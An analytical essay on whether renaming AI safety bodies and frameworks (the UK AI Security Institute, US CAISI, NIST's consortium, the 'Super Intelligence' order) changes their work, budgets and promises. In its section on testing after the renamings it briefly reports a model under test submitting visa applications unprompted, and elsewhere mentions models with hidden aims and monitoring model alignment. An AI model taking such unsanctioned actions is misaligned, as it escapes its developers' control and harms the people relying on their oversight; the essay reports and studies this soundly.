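The institute had opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as funding research on areas critical to national security, such as AI misuse, but the fund also covered failures of critical systems. The larger fund was the one without "security" in its name. The difference in size is probably due to private backers, and the same institute chose the names for different audiences, so the comparison is weak evidence of which word raises more money.

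### Objections to dropping bias

The strongest objections came from organizations concerned with AI's present harm to the public. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harm could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

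Kyle said in defence that other parts of DSIT dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organizations use AI safely and responsibly.

The argument for specialized teams supports this arrangement. But the AI Security Institute has access to leading models before their release, and Kyle did not say that the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the assurance staff would get it too. If they don't, a new model could reach millions of people before anyone in government has tested it for discrimination.

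Birtwistle was right that the official scope had shrunk. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) goes further, arguing that the renaming "removed civil society concerns from scope". That is too sweeping, because manipulation and disruption to society, which also concern campaigners, stayed on the research agenda. Rost's better point is that the scope could easily change because ministers had set up the institute without legislation. Kyle could drop bias without a vote in Parliament, and a later minister could restore it, or drop alignment, in the same way.

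The new name did not give the institute legal powers either. Buzan and his colleagues would expect a government that treats something as a threat to survival to take unusual measures, but the institute still depends on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting skilled staff despite paying less than industry, but notes that it cannot compel a company to share a model.

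The institute has no power to delay a product, which limits what it can achieve even on subjects that clearly fit its name. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's tests before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualized images. Some of this harm fell within the institute's remit because of the word "security" in its name and its criminal misuse team. Dodds asked whether the government should reconsider its voluntary approach.

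### Security departments inside companies

A company can make a similar change by putting AI reviews under its chief information security officer, who protects its computers and data. That officer may already have a large budget, staff on call and the authority to shut down a compromised system. An AI ethics team that has spent years relying on the goodwill of product managers could benefit greatly from reporting to that officer.

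The little evidence available does not show that calling the work "security" brings it more money. In the IAPP survey of AI governance professionals, security departments were the most likely to have less than $100,000 for the work, though very few of the organizations had put them in charge of it. The survey could also have missed some of their spending. For example, a security chief who pays hackers to attack the company's chatbot may record the cost as ordinary security testing rather than AI governance.

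Surveys by companies that sell AI security products would be poor evidence. A vendor benefits from telling customers that their competitors are spending more, and spending on its software may not help people whom an AI system treats unfairly. Better evidence would come from a company that moved its AI reviewers to the security department and published their budget and list of tests from before and after the move. No company appears to have done so.

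The problems a security department might overlook are easier to predict, because its usual methods start with an attacker. Suppose a retailer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, and reviewers find that a rival can trick it into revealing applicants' addresses, that it rejects older people more often than equally qualified younger ones, and that it sometimes tells successful applicants the wrong salary. A security engineer would recognize the stolen addresses at once as her problem. She might send the age discrimination to the legal department and the wrong salaries to the product team, whose manager wants to launch next week.

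Some security measures can even make the neglected problems worse. Developers often train a model on example attacks so that it learns to resist them, but Lin and colleagues warn that doing this aggressively may make the model less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. A security chief whose bonus depends on preventing break-ins could accept that trade-off without seeing complaints from the applicants it affects.

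## Replacing "safety" with "standards", "measurement" and "super intelligence"

Britain called the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France named the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India chose "Impact" for the 2026 meeting in Delhi. In Paris, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Officials elsewhere could learn a good deal about American policy from his speech, but it can't explain the French title, which the organizers had chosen before he arrived.

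In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat the summit titles and the renaming of the British and American institutes as signs of a single retreat, in which governments stopped presenting pre-release checks for catastrophic danger as their main concern. They concede that each change had its own cause. Three different governments chose the three titles, and a host that wants AI companies to invest has a reason to avoid "safety" whatever its officials think about the danger.

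Seth and Sankarapu's own survey of AI rules shows that formal checks were spreading while the summits dropped the word "safety". Between 2019 and early 2026, at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened 17 laws, guidelines and other instruments, which typically call for documented risk management, testing and incident reports. The British institute and several private testers also got more access to models before release. Seth and Sankarapu's main worry about these checks is that watching what a model does can't prove it has no hidden aims. Keeping "Safety" in the summits' titles would not have solved that problem.

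### The US AI Safety Institute

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned his department's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "standards" was already in the name of the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports the reason Lutnick gave. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. In the same statement, he promised that commercial AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". He used "national security" both when criticizing regulation and when promising standards, much as Wolfers had warned in 1952 that politicians could.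 Since he mentioned censorship, he may also have connected "AI safety" with restrictions on what a chatbot can discuss. The institute's job, however, was to test what models could do and how they could fail.

The work changed much less than his statement suggests. FedScoop describes the body's main role as "more or less the same". CAISI was still responsible for testing models for risks, writing guidance on the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, coordinating testing with other agencies and making voluntary agreements with companies. Developers could send models to the same office in July as in May, and the law did not require them to in either month.

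In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) thinks the renaming marks a deeper change, from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. The list of tasks doesn't by itself support this, but Lutnick did want CAISI to take on a new duty, to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI. Those two aims can conflict. If CAISI found, a week before a launch that the White House had praised, that an American model gave useful help with a nerve agent, its director would have to weigh the warning against the duty to promote the product, a harder decision than the head of a body devoted only to safety would face.

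FedScoop compares duties but not budgets or staff, so CAISI could have kept every task and still lost half of its testers or doubled in size.

### The international network

Six months later, the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Its ten members had set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and after a meeting in San Diego it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

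In a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither reason explains why "measurement" suits a fast-moving technology better than "safety". A simpler explanation is that Britain and the United States had both removed "Safety" from their institutes' names that year, so the old title no longer described two members.

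The press release also describes measurement and evaluation as the network's original purpose. Kyle had made a similar claim about the British institute's priorities. Both accounts came after the decision to change the name, so they are weak evidence of what the founders intended.

The network kept all ten members, and Britain became its coordinator. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability and keep records. Making results comparable is difficult. If Japanese testers gave a model ten minutes to break into a practice network, and Canadian testers gave it a day and a set of hacking tools, the same model might fail in Tokyo and succeed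 in Ottawa. People worried about loss of control need this work as much as people who want to sell AI to hospitals do.

Some members still use the old word at home. Singapore and Canada have AI Safety Institutes, while France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. (The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security.) All three published advice for testers, and it would be hard to guess from the advice alone which institutes had "safety" in their names:

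- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product under realistic conditions, and not only the model inside it.
- Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible, but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.
- France's recommended that testers with little time or money first ask which decision their results could change.

The French advice points to a weakness of "measurement" as a name. A test might show that a model helps novices complete 40% of the steps in growing a dangerous virus. Someone must then decide whether 40% is too much. "Safety" implies that the people doing the work have a view on that, whereas a measurement body can publish the figure and leave the decision to others. This may help members with different policies cooperate, since Kenya and the United States can agree on how to run a test without agreeing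 on when to stop a launch, but it also makes it easier for everyone to assume that the decision belongs to someone else.

### The NIST consortium and its amendment

NIST also ran the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which companies, universities and other organizations contributed to measurement standards. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, it grew from about 200 members in 2024 to about 280. The word "safety" in its name evidently did not stop organizations from joining. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026.

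The members' contracts had apparently changed long before the name did. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised cooperation agreement. In it, NIST reportedly no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected from members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". These changes would not have stopped members from using the terms. A university that tested hiring software for discrimination could have continued and called the work "AI fairness" in its own papers, but it would have had less reason to offer that work to the consortium.

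The request fitted President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which had made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). If *Wired* was right about the contracts, NIST narrowed what it asked of members within two months of that order but kept "Safety" in the consortium's name for another 14 months. In that case, using the new name to date the change in scope would put it more than a year too late.

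NIST cites the same order, along with the administration's AI Action Plan, as grounds for the reorganization in 2026. The consortium would keep some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. NIST gave the work to six groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Draft standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
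| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing AI's risks and effects |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI |
| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests |
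| Chemical and biological security | Ways to measure and test AI that bear on chemical and biological security |

NIST said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group from the consortium's earlier form. The group had therefore lapsed at some point, and NIST revived it when the consortium dropped "safety" from its name. An observer who knew only about the name change would have expected NIST to do less of this work.

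The fourth group shows that counting words can mislead. Its name includes "bias", but the problems NIST lists for it do not include unfair treatment of women, minorities or anyone else. NIST runs the group with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that analysts can rely on language models. Analysts need to know if a model invents facts about a foreign army, but that research does little for a job applicant whom a model marks down because of her name.

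Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The number of the 280 members who signed would be an unusually direct measure of uptake, because each organization had to decide whether to accept the new scope. It would matter which members refused. If civil rights groups left, that would suggest the consortium had become less useful to people concerned with discrimination, while small companies might leave just because they lacked the staff to take part. Members who refused would also be responding to the whole amendment, not just the name.

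The new consortium is hard to compare with the old one because, as FedScoop notes, NIST had not published records of the old one's meetings, goals or achievements. A task could have disappeared in 2026 without outsiders knowing it had existed, and some tasks promised in 2024 may never have begun.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

In September 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to use a new name for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to his speech at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

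Trump signed that order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the signing followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows.

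The legal meaning stayed the same. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law, and that agencies need not rewrite old regulations and contracts. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. The term "Super Intelligence" therefore includes a program that predicts when the lifts in a federal building will need repair and schedules the work.

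People in the AI industry mean something very different by "superintelligence". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a *Newsweek* article by Giella (2026), one company founder says it surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress that same week to ban it, and under the federal definition his ban would apply to the lift program. The title "Super Intelligence safety" specialist in an agency's job advertisement would be similarly ambiguous, since the work could be preventing human extinction or checking the repair schedule.

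Giella found on 6 December that officials had mostly complied, though several agencies used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its programme for securing the AI supply chain, first calls it an effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Using the new term in one of these, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), would change its acronym to SXIS. Researchers had presumably named their projects before the order, so the continued use of "AI" looks more like a result of the inconvenience of renaming them than resistance to the order.

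Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", which gave federal staff a reason to comply whatever they thought of the new term. He had no such power over other governments, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of federal terminology. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, predicted that Congress would not say "SI" either, except about a model at or near real superintelligence. Dickey expects organizations to have to manage both vocabularies. A company that sells hiring software could have to answer questions about the same program from a federal agency that calls it "SI" and a Californian agency that calls it "AI".

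The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition and advise on whether to change the existing law, with a deadline of 28 November. On 6 December, Giella was still using the borrowed definition to explain the federal term. A proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic, and two new letters on a web page seem unlikely to bring an agency more staff. The name might affect public trust. "Super" is a compliment, like the "sophisticated" that may have increased trust in Langer and colleagues' experiment, but "super intelligence" may also remind people of films in which machines take over. In practice, people who work on AI risk now have to explain which kind of superintelligence they mean.

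### Testing and safety teams after the renamings

While agencies were dropping "safety", the administration took on more of the work associated with the word. On 2 June 2026, four days after NIST announced the consortium's new name, Trump signed an order on AI "innovation and security". It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

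"Security" replaced "safety" in the title, but it also described the order's content. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as presenting AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Agencies also have to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled threats. Early access to models helps with this, because officials who learn that a model can find flaws in power station software have time to fix them. They could also choose to use that access to check whether a model deceives its developers.

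That autumn, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. No outside attacker was involved. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action by the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Preventing a model from doing things its developers never intended is a standard problem in AI safety, but the body that took it up has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

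The word "safety" returned in December. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on the 3rd, and the White House announced that by the end of the month each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that the companies would announce their plans for introducing controls that monitor "the alignment of models". The stated purpose was to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

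This counts against the idea that the administration rejects safety work, or that its officials are unwilling to use the term. They may have objected mainly to an institute inherited from President Biden, or to the restrictions on speech that Lutnick seemed to have in mind. Officials can also more easily ask a company for a "safety" team after its model has applied for visas.

The companies may not have to do much that is new. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. She lists five commitments with dates, none of which specifies staff numbers or funding. OpenAI and Anthropic already employed people to do this research, so either could keep the first promise by renaming an existing group. Journalists will be able to check in January whether each company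 has a team and an auditor, but without a promised size or budget, they will find it harder to judge whether the team is adequate.

Work on discrimination has fared worse than model testing or weapons research. NIST's contracts reportedly lost the term "AI fairness", and the group with "bias" in its name has other problems to study. If an auditor found that one of the six companies' models rated Black job applicants below equally qualified white ones, the auditor would have to argue that this counted as "model safety". The controls in the December statement are about access to computer systems.

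The British government also set bias aside, but it chose the word "security", which at least suggests a focus on attackers. "Standards" and "measurement" do not suggest that focus. NIST could write a standard for how equally a hiring model must treat men and women, and the difference is among the easier things to measure. The new American names could cover that work, so its absence looks like a policy decision.

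## Whether the name causes the change

The argument that a name changes an organization's work on AI risk has four premises:

1. The name changes what people expect the work to be.
2. Those expectations affect who does the work, what money it gets and which harms it covers.
3. The effect lasts after people find out what the team actually does.
4. The name is more than a sign of a decision that somebody has already taken.

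A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a finance director may well think of hackers when she hears "security" but still set the team's budget by adding 3% to last year's.

There is good evidence that names change expectations. Survey respondents were far more in favor of spending money on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", and players cooperated more when a game's name suggested a community. But these people knew little besides the name, and a manager can ask the head of the AI team what it does. Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment on the five names for AI risk work. Even so, a finance director would probably picture different teams on hearing "alignment" and "security".

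It is less clear that expectations affect resources. The best evidence comes from investment funds, which attracted more money after they added environmental words to their names. But an investor can move money in minutes, while a manager who likes the sound of "AI safety" has to take engineers off a product. OpenAI's Superalignment team had an impressive name but still did not get the computing power it was publicly promised. A name may affect scope more, because turning work away is easy. The head of an "AI security" team can refuse a complaint about biased hiring software by pointing to the word "security".

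Druckman's experiments are evidence against a lasting effect, since framing effects shrank and often disappeared once people had seen the opposite wording. A name may also matter less once colleagues know the team. In interviews by Duran and colleagues, somebody warned that "the RAI people will not be happy", but those people might have earned that reputation under any name. The best argument for a lasting effect is that a decision can outlast the impression behind it. If a company puts its reviewers under the head of security in January because it calls their work "AI security", they will probably still report to her in December, even if everyone knows by then that half of their work is about discrimination.

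Several of the AI cases suggest that the name is only a sign of the change. Kyle announced the British institute's new name and narrower focus together, and NIST reportedly cut "AI fairness" from its consortium's contracts 14 months before it changed the consortium's name. The investment funds are the best evidence that a name can cause change, because money had not begun to flow into them before they changed their names. A name can also be both a sign and a cause. If a minister decides to make bias a lower priority and then renames an institute, the new name did not cause her decision, but it may spread the decision to officials who never read her letter about it.

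*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that what AI companies call safety is closer to security. Singhal defines safety as keeping the risk from a whole system low enough for society to tolerate, and security as enforcing rules the system's owner has written. AI companies write their own thresholds and check their models against them, so Singhal counts their work as security, and thinks the British renaming made the shift explicit. If that is right, the new name partly reflected what the field was already doing. But the definitions are too strict. A company that holds back a model because it could help someone make a nerve agent is trying to protect the public, even if the company chose the threshold itself.

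### Promises that change under the same title

If the name largely determined the work, the work would change little while the name stayed the same. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the best figures on this. It compares successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test models for catastrophic dangers and act on the results. It traces each promise from one version to the next and counts a change as material if it alters, for example, who must act, what triggers the action or how firmly the company binds itself.

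Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the titles of their frameworks when they revised them. Zhu's figures for five of these revisions add up to 266 material changes. The companies weakened, removed or relocated 156 promises, strengthened 33 and added 77. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the development of larger models or delaying their release if its safety procedures fell behind. The second version, under the same title, allowed the company to take interim measures while it put the full safeguards in place.

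Zhu mainly wanted to know how many changes a reader could learn about from the company's own account, such as a list of changes or a blog post. The eight revisions in this part of the study contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts left out 118 of these altogether. For another 134, they mentioned the kind of promise but did not make clear how it had changed. A reader could not have properly identified these 252 changes, or 64% of the total.

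Google DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. The old version of one definition gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The new version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder to check.

Some of Zhu's other findings are weaker than they look. Zhu reports that 75% of the material changes to existing promises weakened, removed or moved them, but the share falls to just under half when 173 new promises are included. Companies' accounts also failed to identify 70% of weakened promises, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. But the difference almost disappears (33% against 30%) if we count only the changes that the accounts left out altogether.

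Anthropic's Claude models helped with the coding and ran the reliability checks, although Anthropic's own framework was in the sample. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The study also compares companies' promises, not their work. A company could weaken its promise to run a test but still run it, or stop running the test without changing the promise.

### Meta's new title

Meta changed its framework's title and contents at the same time. Meta (2025) had called the document the "Frontier AI Framework". In April 2026 the company replaced it with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Neither title contains "safety", "security" or "responsible", but the texts differ a good deal:

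| | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of danger | Would the model "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |
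| Who decides on release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| What Meta publishes | Research papers and model cards | A "preparedness report" on each frontier model it releases |

The change from "stop" to "develop" is smaller than it sounds, because the old text also let Meta resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards. The new text requires Meta to have put the safeguards in place and checked that they work. The new test of danger should also cover more models, because a model can contribute to an attack that would have been possible without it. But Meta may now continue developing a critical model if the risk is "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Of the 81 material changes Zhu counted in this revision, 57 added a promise, 13 strengthened one, and 11 weakened, removed or moved one.

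It is hard to see how the new title could have caused these changes, since Meta published both in the same document. "Scaling", which in AI means training larger models with more data and computing power, suits a framework that lets development continue, but Anthropic used the same word in the title of a policy that promised to pause. The law is a more likely cause of some of the additions. Zhu explains that California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a justification whenever they materially change their frameworks, and Meta now promises to do so. The changes could also have led to the new title, since a company may be more likely to rename a document after rewriting most of it.

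### Institutes that kept "safety"

Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, while Japan and Canada did not. Comparing the four would not necessarily show how the word "safety" affects an institute.

Japan's institute has done well under its old name. It had 31 staff, some on loan from other bodies, while Britain's had about 200, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, like Britain, and to take every precaution on AI security. The government had already set aside ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million at the plan's exchange rate) for the institute in that year's supplementary budget, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. The timetable is more modest than Takaichi's target, with 60 staff in the first year and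 100 within three years.

The work of Japan's institute had been narrow, but the word "safety" doesn't seem to have been the reason. The Cabinet Office found that the institute had mostly written guides for companies. It had not looked for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, or tested whether a model could manipulate people's opinions. The plan attributes these gaps to a shortage of staff and money. With more of both, the institute is to test whether models help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to support government investigations into AI that discriminates in hiring. It is therefore adding security work under the name "safety", and also covering discrimination, which the British "security" institute dropped. The name hasn't kept security officials away either. J-AISI (2026), the institute's description of itself, shows a security team, and the Ministry of Defence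 is one of the 12 participating ministries and agencies.

Canada's institute is smaller. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* gives its initial budget as C$50 million over five years. Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026) reports that its research programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. Ten of the programme's projects deal with subjects such as misinformation and trustworthy models, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Canada also helped pay for the British institute's Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025), so a "safety" institute and a "security" institute were supporting the same fund.

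Four institutes are too few to show that keeping "safety" in the name brings in money. Even if the two that kept the word had the largest budget growth, this would happen by luck one time in six if the names had been assigned at random, because there are six ways to choose two institutes out of four. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in 20.

Governments did not choose the institutes' names at random. The American renaming came five months after a new president took office. The British one came under a Labour government that had inherited the institute from the Conservatives, and the Japanese money came from a prime minister who saw AI as vital to industry and national security. Each of these circumstances could explain an institute's growth, whatever its name. Comparing more countries would make chance a less likely explanation, but it would also introduce more political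 differences that could affect growth.

The institutes also influence one another, which limits their use as a comparison group. Japan's governing party urged the government to use the British institute as its benchmark, and Takaichi took her staffing target from it. If Britain's institute had been smaller, Japan's might have grown less.

President Trump's order to write "Super Intelligence" may allow a better comparison, because agencies had to adopt the term regardless of their opinion of it or the work they did. Researchers could compare the change in applications for federal AI jobs after the order with the change for similar jobs in California, where the governor kept "artificial intelligence". But the order changed the name of the technology, so we could learn little from it about whether to call a team "ethics" or "security".

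### The cases in four groups

Organizations have changed the name, the work, both or neither:

| | Work or promises changed | Work mostly stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Name changed** | Britain's institute, which dropped bias and added criminal misuse; Meta's framework | The US institute, which kept its main tasks; the international network of institutes |
| **Name kept** | Japan's institute; the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; NIST's consortium in 2025, if *Wired* was right about its contracts | Canada's institute |

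Some of these placements are debatable. Britain's institute continued most of its research, so someone who cares mainly about loss of control could move it to the right-hand column.

The table shows that work can change without a new name and that a new name can leave the work much as it was, but not that names have no effect. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do, but smoking still causes it. To estimate an effect, we would need to know how often work changes in organizations that change the name and in those that don't. We can't get those rates from these cases, because people wrote about them because something had changed. The bottom right-hand cell is probably by far the largest in reality, since people rarely write about a team that keeps both its name and its work.

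### Decoupling and safetywashing

An organization can also change a name to satisfy outsiders while its staff carry on as before, which is a form of decoupling. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A company without a safety department, for example, may look negligent. But following the official structure to the letter can get in the way of the work, so organizations let the work depart from it. They also avoid checking too closely how far the two differ, and rely on everyone's good faith.

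If investors began to ask a software company about "AI security", the company could rename its responsible AI team within a week, but hiring people who can attack its models would take months. A name is one of the easiest parts of an organization's official structure to change, so we should expect names to change with fashion more quickly than the work does.

Decoupling policy from practice can happen without any intent to deceive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination, the gap could arise unintentionally. Similarly, a head office might announce "AI safety reviews" while its teams in Berlin and Singapore each keep using their old privacy checklist because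 nobody has told them what to change.

Zhu thinks decoupling helps explain why companies reported strengthened promises more often than weakened ones. It would also fit the unchanged titles, since a familiar title can reassure readers while the promises under it loosen. But Zhu makes no claim about intent, and the people who write lists of changes may simply be more excited about what they added.

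Safetywashing is a different problem, in which people do real work but give it a misleading name. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word for presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they checked whether safety tests mostly measure general ability.

The researchers first gave each model a single ability score, based on the pattern that best explained the differences between models on a set of tests in subjects like mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on ability, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no relation. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which they treat as a test of alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two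 answers. Pairs of ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these "alignment" tests were about as closely related to ability as the ability tests were to one another.

A company could therefore report progress on alignment because a larger model scored higher on such a test, even if it would have trained that model anyway. The study used models from 2024 and earlier, and people who worry about losing control of AI are unlikely to accept a popularity vote as a test of alignment. Still, the study shows a danger in judging uptake by money or headcount. A company could double the budget of its "alignment" team and spend all of the increase on making its chatbot more helpful.

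### An experiment with managers

A randomized experiment could test the name's effect directly. Researchers would show managers who control budgets the same proposal, for example to spend $600,000 and assign six people to examine a customer service assistant before its release. Only the name of the work would differ, chosen at random for each manager from AI ethics, responsible AI, AI safety, alignment and AI security. Each manager would then decide whether to fund the work, which department should own it and which harms from a list it should cover.

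The number of managers needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 50% of managers would approve the proposal under one name and 60% under another. The usual standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. This means that if the names made no difference, the researchers would wrongly find one 5% of the time, and that if the ten-point difference were real, they would find it 80% of the time. The number of managers per name is then roughly

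(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 from the 80% power and 0.1 is the difference in approval. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researchers would need about 390 managers per name, or 1,950 for all five. The IAPP survey of AI governance professionals, with about 670 respondents, would have been too small to compare even two names.

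Five names also make ten possible pairs, so there are ten chances for a difference to appear by luck. The simplest correction is to test each pair at the 0.5% significance level, which raises the requirement to about 660 managers per name, or 3,300 in all. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 50% to 55%, would require nearly 1,600 managers per name even without the correction.

The researchers could also test whether the name still matters when managers know what the work includes. Half of the managers would get a one-paragraph proposal, and the other half would get a full list of the tests, including one for discrimination. If managers approved "security" more often only with the short version, a team could solve the problem by describing its work fully. If managers who read the full list still struck out the discrimination test when the work was called "security", a team that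 cared about that test would have good reason to avoid the name. Detecting a change in the gap between two names takes about four times as many people as detecting a gap of that size, so the researchers should probably limit this part to two names.

The researchers would choose each name at random, so it could not reflect an earlier decision about the work. Managers might still take "security" as a hint about what their leaders want. To find out how much that matters, the researchers could tell some managers that the name is only a working title.

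The managers would be spending imaginary money, but a large company could run a version with real stakes. It could offer all its product teams the same review before release, call it a "safety review" in some invitations and a "security review" in others, and record how many teams accept and how many hours they give it. Both names would have to describe the review accurately. Teams that work together would compare their invitations, so the company should assign the names by division, and it would need many divisions for the result to mean much.
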